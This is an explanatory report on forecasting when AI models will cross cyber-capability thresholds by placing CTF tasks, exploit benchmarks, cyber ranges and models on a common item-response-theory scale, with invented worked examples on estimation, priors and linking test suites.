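# Putting cyber tasks on a common difficulty scale to forecast when AI will cross capability thresholds

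## What cyber evaluators measure and what they want to forecast

A cyber evaluation tests how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AI developers run these tests on their own models before release. Government bodies also run them, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. Private laboratories such as Irregular build test suites for both. The results inform decisions about safeguards and release, so evaluators want to know both what today's models can do and roughly when a future model will be able to do something dangerous, such as developing new attacks on well-defended software without human help.

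Changes in the tests make it hard to forecast when AI will cross a capability threshold. Evaluators replace easy tests with harder ones as models improve, so a score of 60% on a test from 2024 has no fixed relation to a score of 60% on a test from 2026. Statistical methods from educational testing can place all the tasks and models on one scale, which makes it possible to see progress over several years.

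### The kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest evaluations. The model answers security questions, often multiple-choice, and a program checks the answers against a key. Language models wrote the questions in several well-known sets (SecEval, SecQA, CyberMetric) from textbooks and technical documents, and according to *CyberCertBench* (2026), the top models often answer nearly all such questions correctly. These sets test what a model knows about security, so a high score doesn't show that it can break into a system.

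Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, borrowed from hacking competitions, require the model to act. The evaluator hides a string of characters, the flag, on a vulnerable machine, and the model passes if it recovers the string. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, an AISI speaker says these tasks are attractive because grading requires only a string match. The drawback, according to the same speaker, is that the result is binary, so a model that came within one step of the flag scores the same as one that never got started.

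In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues collected forty CTF tasks from four professional competitions and recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each, from two minutes to almost 25 hours. The best of the eight models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier, solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints. Without hints, no model solved a task that took the fastest team more than eleven minutes.

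Exploit-development tests use flaws in real software. An exploit uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner does not allow, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes this skill from finding the flaw. The tests usually give the model a description of a known flaw and score the result it reaches, but they define success differently. CyberGym, with 1,507 past flaws, requires the model to cause a crash that does not occur in the repaired version of the program. ExploitGym, with 898, counts a success only when the model can run code of its own choosing on the target. ExploitBench gives partial credit on a scale of sixteen results, the highest of which is also running code of the model's choosing. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported ExploitBench scores in their joint assessment of a Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary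 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many connected steps. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about twenty machines. The full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around twenty hours. Evaluators group the steps into nine milestones so that they can score a run that stalls halfway (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

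Newer tests have no planted route. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, models must achieve a specified outcome against real phones, databases and network services, using any route they can find. Irregular has to estimate how hard each challenge is because nobody knows in advance whether a way in exists.

Outside the question sets, the model works as an agent, and every score depends partly on the scaffold and the token budget. The scaffold is the software that lets the model run commands, read the output and carry on. The token budget is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. AISI often allows 2.5 million tokens on a self-contained task and up to 100 million on a range. Evaluators also count attempts differently. According to Epoch AI, AISI reports the average success of single attempts on its CTF tasks, while OpenAI gives a model sixteen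 tries at each of its internal ranges and records a pass if any of them works. A pass rate therefore means little without the scaffold, the token budget and the number of tries.

### Task tiers

Evaluators commonly sort tasks into tiers, grouping those they judge to need a similar level of skill. AISI defines its four tiers by the experience a human would need. The counts below come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used 70 of the full suite's 96 tasks.

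| Tier | Human experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Tiers make progress easy to describe. In late 2023 models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks, and by late 2025 the best averaged 50%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at such tasks.

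But tiers only rank tasks by difficulty. We can't tell from the labels whether the step from practitioner to expert is as large as the step from apprentice to practitioner, or three times as large. The labels are also defined inconsistently. The *Trends Report* defines "apprentice" as less than one year of experience, while the later comparison defines it as one to three years. Irregular uses five levels in its main challenge set, from "strawman" to "expert", and four different bands in FrontierCyber, and its definition of "expert" differs from AISI's. The 70-task set has only eight expert tasks, so each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of that tier's score. In AISI's results for Mythos Preview, the token budget also differed by tier, with 50 million tokens per attempt on the upper two tiers and 2.5 million on the lower two.

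### Capability thresholds and the need for warning

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, set out in a developer's or government's policy, at which extra safeguards or decisions are due. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, compared its members' policies in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) and found that their cyber thresholds mostly concern models that greatly help unskilled people mount sophisticated attacks and models that carry out whole attacks alone. Policies describe these thresholds in words, so evaluators need threshold-level tasks, chosen so that solving them reliably would be evidence that a model has crossed a threshold. The Forum cautions that one evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive.

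Testing a finished model shows whether it has crossed a threshold, but by then much of the time that developers need to build safeguards and defenders need to repair systems has gone. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the gap between the point when defenders know of or anticipate a capability and the point when malicious users can make practical use of it. Earlier warning lengthens this buffer by starting it sooner. Malicious users can soon get similar capabilities from open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that harder CTF tasks that defeated most novices working with chatbots from August 2025 are now within reach of people with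 no security expertise.

A case from December 2026 shows how a capability can appear without warning. After models began to finish The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no planted attack route. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt and that the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several limits of the result, including the absence of human defenders and a misconfigured router that gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. The result still shows a problem for forecasting, because a success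 rate that stays at zero and then jumps to 100% gives no warning of the jump.

### Why success rates cannot give that warning

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it can no longer measure improvement. Most of the older cyber tests are saturated. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that Armadin's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026). AISI's self-contained tasks are nearly saturated too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens.

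When a test is saturated, meaning that models score near its maximum, it can hide large differences between them. When Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared, some observers judged them about equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to comparisons on tests where both models scored near the top. Mythos Preview was well ahead on newer exploit-development tests that were not yet saturated. The highest achievable score on a test may also be below 100%. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws permit the required result at all, so a model scoring 60% may have almost nothing left to solve.

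New tests have the opposite problem of being too hard. When Irregular introduced a suite of realistic attack scenarios in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, every model it had tried scored zero, so the scores could not show which model was closest to succeeding.

Few models have results on both old and new tests, which makes it hard to join the two records. For example, OpenAI ran one version of its CTF suite on o3 and earlier models, and a rebuilt version on GPT-5 and later models.

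An invented example combines these problems. Five models come out six months apart. Test A is old, Test B is harder than Test A, and Test C consists of threshold-level tasks.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12% | not run | not run |
| Model 2 | 50% | not run | not run |
| Model 3 | 88% | 12% | not run |
| Model 4 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| Model 5 | not run | 88% | 12% |

On Test A, progress seems to taper off, with Model 3 gaining 38 points over its predecessor and Model 4 only ten, but on Test B, Model 4 gained 38. Averaging each model's scores is even more misleading, because Models 2 to 5 all average exactly 50%, so the two-year record would show no progress after the first six months. Test C contains the tasks that matter, and a straight line through its two scores rises ten points every half-year, reaching 50% almost two years after Model 5.

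That forecast is badly wrong. The figures all follow one rule, under which each model improves on the last by the same amount and the chance of success depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. Under this rule, Model 6 scores 50% on Test C six months after Model 5, and Model 7 scores 88%. The table shows this steady progress only when its columns are read together.

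Having Model 4's scores on both the oldest test and the newest doesn't help much either. If Test A has fifty tasks, 98% is 49 passes, one short of a perfect score, and a perfect score sets no upper limit on the model's ability. Scores near the middle of the range are far more informative, which is why the overlap through Test B matters.

### One scale for tasks and models

The proposal is to estimate an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task on the same scale, instead of comparing percentages. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at the task half the time. Evaluators can then plot the ability of the best models against their release dates, extend the trend, and see when it reaches the difficulty of the threshold-level tasks.

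The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners set new questions each year but still have to compare pupils across years. It relies on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from which test-takers answered which questions correctly. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) places its ability estimates for AI systems in this tradition. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) describes the AI version, in which the agent replaces the pupil and the task replaces the exam question.

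Researchers already use it on security tasks. *CWE-bench* (2026) includes such a scale for eleven agents and 250 tasks, with four attempts by each agent at each task. The scale places 66 tasks above the strongest agent, meaning that the fitted model puts that agent's chance of solving each one below 50%. Refitting the scale to resampled data gave between 48 and 78 such tasks, so this count is uncertain even within a single test where every agent took every task.

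A forecast across many tests and several years needs four things.

1. A response model, which is a formula that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success. IRT supplies several.
2. Links between tests. Some tasks or some models must appear in both of two tests, as Models 3 and 4 do for Tests A and B. Otherwise each test has a scale of its own, and nothing fixes how far apart the two lie.
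3. A position for the threshold. Threshold-level tasks need a difficulty on the scale while there is still time for warning, which may mean before any model has solved one. At that stage the pass/fail record shows only that they are hard.
4. A trend in the ability of the best models over time, with a reason to think it will continue. AISI fits an exponential curve to its own record of cyber progress and warns that the curve "is not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both just landed well above it.

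## How item response theory estimates ability and difficulty

Evaluators see only whether each model passes or fails a task. From these results, they estimate each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) by finding the values that make the observed results most likely.

### The one-parameter model

The simplest response model describes each task by one number, its difficulty. It is easiest to derive from odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a model's odds on a task equal exp(θ), which grows with ability, divided by exp(δ), which grows with difficulty:

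odds = exp(θ) / exp(δ) = exp(θ − δ)

The chance of success is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which gives the one-parameter model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

The natural logarithm of the odds is then θ − δ, measured in logits. A model succeeds 73% of the time on a task one logit below its ability, 88% of the time on a task two logits below, and 98% of the time on a task four logits below. The invented scores on Tests A, B and C follow this formula, with each model two logits more able, and each test four logits harder, than the one before.

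Other S-shaped curves would also turn the gap between ability and difficulty into a probability, but with this one, the ratio of two models' odds of success on the same task is exp(θ₁ − θ₂), so the task's difficulty cancels out. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, explains that this cancellation lets evaluators compare models that took different tasks, provided the formula fits the data. Psychometricians call the formula the Rasch model.

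### From a pass/fail table to estimates

In this invented example, three models each attempt four tasks once.

| | Task W | Task X | Task Y | Task Z | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | pass | fail | fail | fail | 1 |
| Model B | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| Model C | fail | pass | pass | pass | 3 |

For any proposed abilities and difficulties, the formula gives a probability for each of the twelve results. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole table, assuming local independence (once ability is known, success on one task doesn't change the probability of success on another). Maximum likelihood estimation finds the abilities and difficulties that make this product as large as possible. At those values, each model's predicted chances of success add up to the number of tasks it solved, and each task's add up to the number of models that solved it.

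No direct solution exists, so Briggs, in *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, alternates between models and tasks:

1. Set all difficulties to zero. Each model's ability is then the logarithm of its passes divided by its failures, which gives −1.10, 0 and 1.10.
2. Hold those abilities fixed and find the difficulties that fit best. Tasks W and X come out at −0.83, and Y and Z at 0.83.
3. Re-estimate the abilities with the new difficulties, centre them on zero, and repeat until the numbers stop moving.

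After a few rounds the estimates settle.

| | Chance on W or X (δ = −0.87) | Chance on Y or Z (δ = 0.87) | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = −1.29) | 40% | 10% | 1 |
| Model B (θ = 0) | 71% | 29% | 2 |
| Model C (θ = 1.29) | 90% | 60% | 3 |

Model C failed an easy task and solved both hard ones, but its estimated ability would be the same if it had solved any other three of the four tasks. When all models take the same tasks, the one-parameter model ranks them by how many they solve.

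Likewise, a task's estimated difficulty depends only on how many models solved it, so testing a few models can distinguish only a few levels of difficulty. Tasks W and X have equal estimated difficulties because two models solved each. With three models and one attempt per task, a task that some models solve and others fail has one or two passes, so only two levels of difficulty are possible. With twenty models, at most nineteen levels are possible.

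The estimates are also very uncertain. Even if the difficulties were known exactly, the estimate of Model C's ability would have a standard error of about 1.2 logits, and its 95% interval, from −1.1 to 3.7, would include the estimate for Model B.

### The zero point, the unit and chess-style points

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding five to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. The data therefore cannot determine where zero lies, and evaluators set it by convention, for example by making the average ability zero. This means an ability of 2 is not "twice" an ability of 1, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Whether equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in practice is a separate question that matters for forecasting.

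The size of the unit is a convention too. Many published scales use the unit of the Elo system for ranking chess players, in which a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of winning. The natural logarithm of ten is about 2.303, so one logit is 400/2.303, or about 174 points.

CAISI (2026) used a scale of this kind to evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, fitting a one-parameter model to results from 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a 95% margin of error of 28 points. These scores are meaningful only relative to others on the same scale. The 460-point gap is about 2.6 logits, which means GPT-5.5 has about fourteen times the odds of solving a given task. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

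### Adding discrimination

Some tasks separate strong models from weak ones better than others. A task with a clear goal and reliable grading may be nearly impossible below a certain ability and nearly certain above it. On a task with an unreliable server, strong models sometimes fail and the curve is flatter. The two-parameter model gives each task a discrimination, a, which sets the steepness of its curve:

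P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability is one logit above a task's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if the task's discrimination is 1, 88% if it is 2, and 62% if it is 0.5.

When tasks differ in discrimination, a model's estimated ability depends on a weighted score, which is the sum of the discriminations of the tasks it solved. Suppose that Tasks W, X, Y and Z keep their difficulties and have discriminations of 0.5, 1, 1 and 2. Model D solves W and X, for a weighted score of 1.5, and Model E solves W and Z, for 2.5. Both solve two of the four tasks, but the maximum likelihood estimate of ability is −0.11 for Model D and 0.73 for Model E.

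Model E ranks higher than Model D only because Task Z has a higher discrimination than Task X, not because Z is harder. If X had a discrimination of 2 and Z had 1, with their difficulties unchanged, Model D would rank higher. The ranking therefore depends on discrimination values that evaluators must estimate from the same small table.

In the two-parameter model, a 400-point gap between two AI models means ten times the odds of success only on tasks with a discrimination of 1, because the log-odds gap is a(θ₁ − θ₂) and the discrimination a differs from task to task. The unit of the scale is also arbitrary, since doubling all abilities and difficulties and halving all discriminations changes no prediction. Analysts usually fix the unit by setting the standard deviation of the abilities to 1, which makes it depend on which AI models they tested.

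The two-parameter model can fit data that the one-parameter model fits badly, and it identifies tasks that provide little information about ability. But it needs more data. Briggs suggests that the alternating method needs roughly twenty or more tasks to give stable discriminations. CAISI chose the one-parameter version for its "simplicity and strong predictive performance". That seems the right default for a few dozen AI models, with the two-parameter version used to check whether the rankings change. Multiple-choice questions need a third parameter for lucky guesses, but guessing hardly matters when an AI model must recover a long random flag.

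### What "ability" means

A score of 60% on a test is an observed result, whereas an ability of 1.3 depends on a formula that somebody chose. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, accept this distinction and argue that evaluators should state a "theory of capability", an account of what capability is and how it produces the observed results, before interpreting any score. Item response theory defines ability as whatever generates the pattern of successes under the assumed formula. Other theories define capability as average performance or as mastery of a list of separate skills.

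To show that the choice of theory matters, they applied four theories to seven small open models on eight kinds of task, using several rewordings of each question. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike, but sometimes gave different pictures of a model's capability. One Qwen model was equally accurate on two kinds of task, but item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate on the one with easier questions. Under a third theory, a model's apparent social reasoning depended on whether the analysis included world knowledge as a separate skill.

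Average accuracy also rests on assumptions, since it treats every question as equally informative. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the number of questions solved captures all the information in the results about ability only when the one-parameter model holds, meaning that success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Someone who ranks models by average score and assumes no information is lost is therefore relying on that model without checking it.

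Forecasters can best meet the objection by converting abilities back into predictions. A policy threshold concerns what a model can do, so an evaluator should report the model's predicted chance of success on particular tasks alongside its ability. Jo and Wilson also object that item response theory treats unexplained failures as random, although a change in wording or settings can shift an AI model's results systematically. This criticism is harder to answer. They propose that evaluators fill in an "Evaluation Card" stating what a higher score means, what structure they assume the tasks have and which sources of variation they held fixed. Evaluators would then check whether their conclusions hold under a different theory.

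*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar case for explicit models. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A single percentage conflates the two. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators concerned with a capability threshold usually want generalized accuracy, since attackers will not restrict themselves to the tasks in the test.

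The generalized linear mixed model is closely related to the one-parameter model. It treats the questions' difficulties as draws from a common distribution, so the results on all questions inform the estimate for each. NIST's *New Report* describes the method's use on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. When its assumptions held, the method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower margins of error. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels assigned by the question writers. This is a reason to be careful with difficulty tiers based on expert judgement, although the questions were not cyber tasks.

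### Which tasks carry information

Evaluators learn most about a model from a task when the result is hard to predict. Fisher information measures how much they learn. For one attempt it equals a²p(1 − p), where a is the task's discrimination and p is the model's chance of success. With a discrimination of 1, the information is 0.25 at a 50% chance, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.02 at 98%. One task that a model solves half the time gives about as much information as thirteen that it solves 98% of the time.

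The standard error of an ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. If Tests A and B each have fifty tasks, Model 4's score of 50% on Test B gives a standard error of 0.28 logits, or 49 points. Its score of 98% on Test A gives a standard error of about one logit, or 175 points.

The information a task gives about ability depends on the square of its discrimination, so a task with a discrimination of 2 gives up to four times as much information as one with a discrimination of 1. However, it gives that information over a narrower range of abilities. If a test contained only such tasks, they would need to be closely spaced in difficulty to measure several generations of models.

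By the same formula, a task's difficulty is best estimated from models that solve it about half the time. Models whose ability is far above or below that difficulty add little information. A task that every model fails has no finite maximum likelihood estimate of difficulty, which is the central problem in placing threshold-level tasks on the scale early.

### Priors and the choice of estimator

Maximum likelihood has the same problem with a perfect score, which gives an infinite ability estimate. Bayesian estimation prevents this by adding a prior, which describes which values are plausible before anyone sees the results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* gives a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 as a standard choice for abilities. The estimate is then a compromise between the prior and the data.

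The prior can greatly affect ability estimates for the newest models. If a model solves all four tasks in the worked example, and the difficulties are held at their fitted values, its most probable ability is 1.12 under the standard prior. Raising the prior's standard deviation to 2 gives 2.14, which is 177 points higher on the same evidence. The standard prior also pulls Model C down from 1.29 to 0.55. The prior would hardly matter with hundreds of informative tasks, but the available tests give little information about a leading model that scores near the top of all of them. An evaluator who extends a trend through such a model's estimate should show how the estimate moves under other reasonable priors.

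Another weakness of the alternating method is that it estimates a separate ability for every test-taker, and the errors in those abilities distort the task estimates. In the one-parameter model with many test-takers, the estimated difficulties are too far from zero by a known factor of n/(n − 1), where n is the number of tasks. That is a third too far with four tasks and about 3% with thirty. In the two-parameter model, Briggs finds that discriminations are typically inflated by 10–20%, with no simple correction, and adding test-takers does not remove the error.

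Marginal maximum likelihood fits the task parameters by averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities, usually a bell curve, rather than estimating each ability at the same time. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws thousands of plausible sets of abilities and task parameters, which shows the full range of uncertainty but takes a lot of computing. Variational inference replaces that sampling with a faster approximation. Neural estimators train a network to produce the abilities and task parameters.

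### What goes wrong with few models

Psychometricians built the standard tools for tests with many people and comparatively few questions, whereas AI results usually cover few models and many questions. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* lists a table for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, with 19 models and 1,792 questions. Several developers also release models of similar strength within weeks of each other, and older models bunch together at much lower levels, so AI models are not a random sample from a bell curve.

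In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared four estimation methods, namely marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural estimator. They simulated results under three common item response models, using task parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks. Because they had set the true values, they could measure the error in each estimate, which nobody can do with a real benchmark. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they examined whether each method could run at all, how well it handled larger tables, and how reliably it recovered the ranking of language models, their predicted performance and the characteristics of the tasks.

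Classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that did scale could give unreliable rankings and task estimates when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Jiang and colleagues conclude that item response theory can support or distort claims about AI, depending on the number of models, the distribution of their abilities and the checks analysts run.

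Cyber test sets hold tens or hundreds of tasks, few enough for the classical methods, so evaluators can mostly ignore the problem of size. The shortage of models is a more serious concern, since the CWE-bench scale is based on eleven agents.

The information formula shows why the distribution of the models' abilities matters as much as the number of models. Suppose twenty models each attempt a task once, and every discrimination equals 1.

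| Where the twenty models lie | Standard error of the task's difficulty |
|---|---|
| All level with the task | 0.45 logits (78 points) |
| Ten 3 logits below it, ten 3 logits above | 1.05 logits (183 points) |
| Seventeen 4 logits below it, three level with it | 0.98 logits (170 points) |

In the clustered case, nearly all the weak models fail and nearly all the strong ones pass, so the difficulty could lie almost anywhere between the two groups. The skewed case resembles a hard exploit task that only the newest models have any chance of solving. The three strongest models provide about 70% of the information about its difficulty, and each of the other seventeen adds little.

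These standard errors also roughly indicate how many models are needed. Even if every model's ability matched the task's difficulty, estimating that difficulty with a 95% margin of error of half a logit would take about 62 models with one attempt each. Twenty models give a margin of about 0.9 logits at best, and forty give about 0.6. These figures assume the models' abilities are known, so real margins are wider. Estimating discriminations takes even more data.

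### Working with 20 to 40 models

The most direct way to reduce the random error in the table above is to run each model on each task repeatedly. A person who retakes a question remembers it, but an evaluator can restart an AI model from the same state as often as the budget allows. Ten independent attempts by each model at each task would cut the error by a factor of about three. They would not make the models more varied, however. If all twenty models share a weakness, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data, two hundred attempts will produce a precise estimate that the task is hard, even though a model without that weakness may find it easy.

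The choice of models matters for the same reason. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* sets out a procedure for this.

The 2026 paper ranks the available models by overall capability, divides the ranking into roughly equal intervals and takes one model from each, plus a few extra from the top and bottom. Each model then attempts each task up to 32 times. The paper adds that agent tasks typically require strong proprietary models, so for hard cyber tasks the useful models to add are those near the frontier.

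Another approach is to create more test-takers. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) used an "artificial crowd" of machine-learning models in place of human respondents. This works for small classifiers, which researchers can train by the hundred. But hacking agents cost far too much to train in those numbers, and weakened copies of one model would tend to fail on the same tasks.

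Evaluators can also reuse existing difficulty estimates. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) provides them for 22 language-model datasets, along with software that picks the most informative questions for each new model. With the difficulties fixed, a new model needs only enough attempts to estimate its ability. CAISI similarly used item response theory to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on 285 hard CTF tasks from its results on a subset. The first calibration still requires responses from a large number of test-takers, as the Stanford paper acknowledges.

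A few checks show whether the fitted scale is trustworthy. Analysts can refit the scale with one AI model left out at a time to see whether the difficulty estimates depend on any single model. They can also look for tasks that strong models fail more often than weak ones, a common sign of a broken task. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that when researchers applied tests of this kind to nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that as many as 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid. Such a pattern can also mean that the task draws on a different skill, so analysts should inspect the task before deleting it.

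The most relevant check for a forecaster is to split the models by release date. The analyst fits the scale to models released before some cutoff, estimates each later model's ability from part of its results, and predicts the rest. If the predictions fail for models released six months after the cutoff, the scale is a poor basis for predicting models that do not exist yet.

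## How separate tests are linked onto one scale

An evaluator who fits item response theory separately to a 2024 test suite and a 2026 one gets two scales. Each has its own zero, usually the average ability of the AI models that took that suite, and sometimes its own unit, so 300 points may represent quite different abilities on the two scales. Linking the tests means finding the rule that converts positions on one scale to positions on the other.

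### Equating and weaker kinds of link

Equating is the strictest form of linking. It makes the scores on two tests interchangeable, so that nobody has a reason to prefer one test to the other. Examination boards, for example, build each year's paper to the same plan and equate it with the previous year's. Psychometricians require the two tests to measure the same skill, at nearly the same difficulty and with the same reliability. The conversion between scores must also be the same for every group of test-takers. Dorans and Holland (2000) warn in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* that if two tests don't meet these requirements, the conversion may depend on who took them.

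The apprentice and expert tiers of a cyber suite cannot meet these requirements. They differ in difficulty by design, and they may call on different skills, since a known method often solves an apprentice task while an expert task may need a new one. They also differ in how reliably they measure any given model, just as Test A, where Model 4 scored 98%, measured that model's ability far less precisely than Test B, where it scored 50%, and a conversion table cannot make Test A's measurement more precise.

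A forecast can use a weaker link because it needs only an estimate of where each model and task lies on the scale, with a realistic margin of error. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) calls one such link "calibration". It suits tests that share a framework but differ in length or statistical characteristics, including tests for different school grades.

Evaluators can check how much a link depends on the test-takers by computing it twice, once from one developer's models and once from another's. Dorans and Holland devised measures of such differences between groups. If the two scales are 300 points apart when computed from one developer's models and 420 points apart when computed from the other's, a single conversion hides that 120-point difference.

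### Vertical scaling in schools

Schools face the same problem when they track a pupil's progress over several years. Eight-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds cannot usefully sit the same test, so test designers put some of the same questions into the tests of neighbouring grades. The tutorial *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt* describes these common questions as a bridge between two grades, and extends the method to a chain of many grades. Psychometricians call this vertical scaling. The Florida Department of Education, for example, planned to use its 2001 test results to put grades 3 to 10 on a single scale, which takes seven links between neighbouring grades.

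If one AI model solves a task 40% of the time and its successor solves it 60% of the time, the one-parameter model puts them 0.81 logits, or 141 points, apart. The evaluator doesn't need to know how hard the task is.

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes how the psychologist Louis Thurstone put the questions of an early intelligence test on a continuous scale in 1925. The test's designers had sorted the questions by age group, but on Thurstone's scale the questions were bunched together at some levels and scarce at others. A cyber suite with tiers based on expert judgement could have the same fault, and the tier labels would not show it.

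Vertical scales also depend on the design and statistical method, so psychometricians who choose differently can use the same tests and get different estimates of how much pupils improve each year. Evaluators should expect the same when they measure yearly progress in AI.

### Linking through shared tasks

One way to link two suites is to reuse some tasks from the old suite, unchanged, in the new one. These shared tasks are called anchors.

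1. Fit each suite separately, which gives every anchor a difficulty on both scales.
2. Subtract each anchor's new difficulty from its old one.
3. Average these gaps.
4. Add the average to every ability and difficulty on the new scale.

This invented example has five anchors, with difficulties in points.

| Anchor task | Old scale | New scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 200 | −140 | 340 |
| Q | 500 | 80 | 420 |
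| R | 800 | 620 | 180 |
| S | 1,100 | 570 | 530 |
| T | 1,400 | 1,120 | 280 |

The average gap is 350 points, so an ability of 500 on the new scale is equivalent to 850 on the old one. If each scale's zero is the average ability of the models tested on it, the models that took the new suite are on average 350 points more able than those that took the old one.

If the data were perfect and the scales differed only by a constant shift, all five gaps would be equal. Their scatter shows how uncertain the link is. The gaps have a standard deviation of 133 points, and dividing this by the square root of five gives a standard error of 60 points. Twenty anchors with the same scatter would halve the standard error.

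A single anchor can greatly affect the estimated shift. Task S looks 225 points easier in the new results than the other anchors suggest, perhaps because somebody published a solution between the two tests. Without Task S, the shift would be 305 points. An evaluator who finds such an anchor should look for a cause before deciding whether to drop it, because dropping every outlying anchor makes the link look more precise than it is.

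### Linking through shared models

Evaluators can also run the same models on both suites and compare each model's two ability estimates, even if the suites share no tasks. In the next example, evaluators ran four models on both suites, and a shift alone no longer aligns the two sets of estimates.

| Model | New scale | Old scale | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100 | 590 | 490 |
| G | 300 | 830 | 530 |
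| H | 500 | 1,070 | 570 |
| I | 700 | 1,310 | 610 |

The gap grows by 40 points from each model to the next, because 200 points on the new scale correspond to 240 on the old one. The conversion therefore needs a stretch as well as a shift:

old = A × new + B

The mean-sigma method sets A to the standard deviation of the old abilities divided by that of the new ones, which gives 1.2. It then sets B so that the averages match. The old abilities average 950 and the new ones 400, so B is 950 − 1.2 × 400, or 470.

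The conversion can stretch a suite's scale when the suite's tasks separate strong models from weak ones less sharply, perhaps because of unreliable servers. The one-parameter model assumes that every task has the same discrimination, so it fits these results by placing the models closer together. When the conversion stretches the new scale by 1.2, the new tasks' discrimination on the old scale becomes 1/1.2, or 0.83.

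Ignoring the stretch causes the most error for threshold-level tasks, which are the ones forecasters most need to convert. A model of average ability, at 400 on the new scale, converts to 950 on the old scale whether we use a pure shift of 550 points or the full conversion. But a threshold-level task at 1,200, well above all four models, converts to 1,750 under the pure shift and 1,910 under the full conversion. If the best models gain 300 points a year on the old scale, that 160-point difference moves the forecast by about six months.

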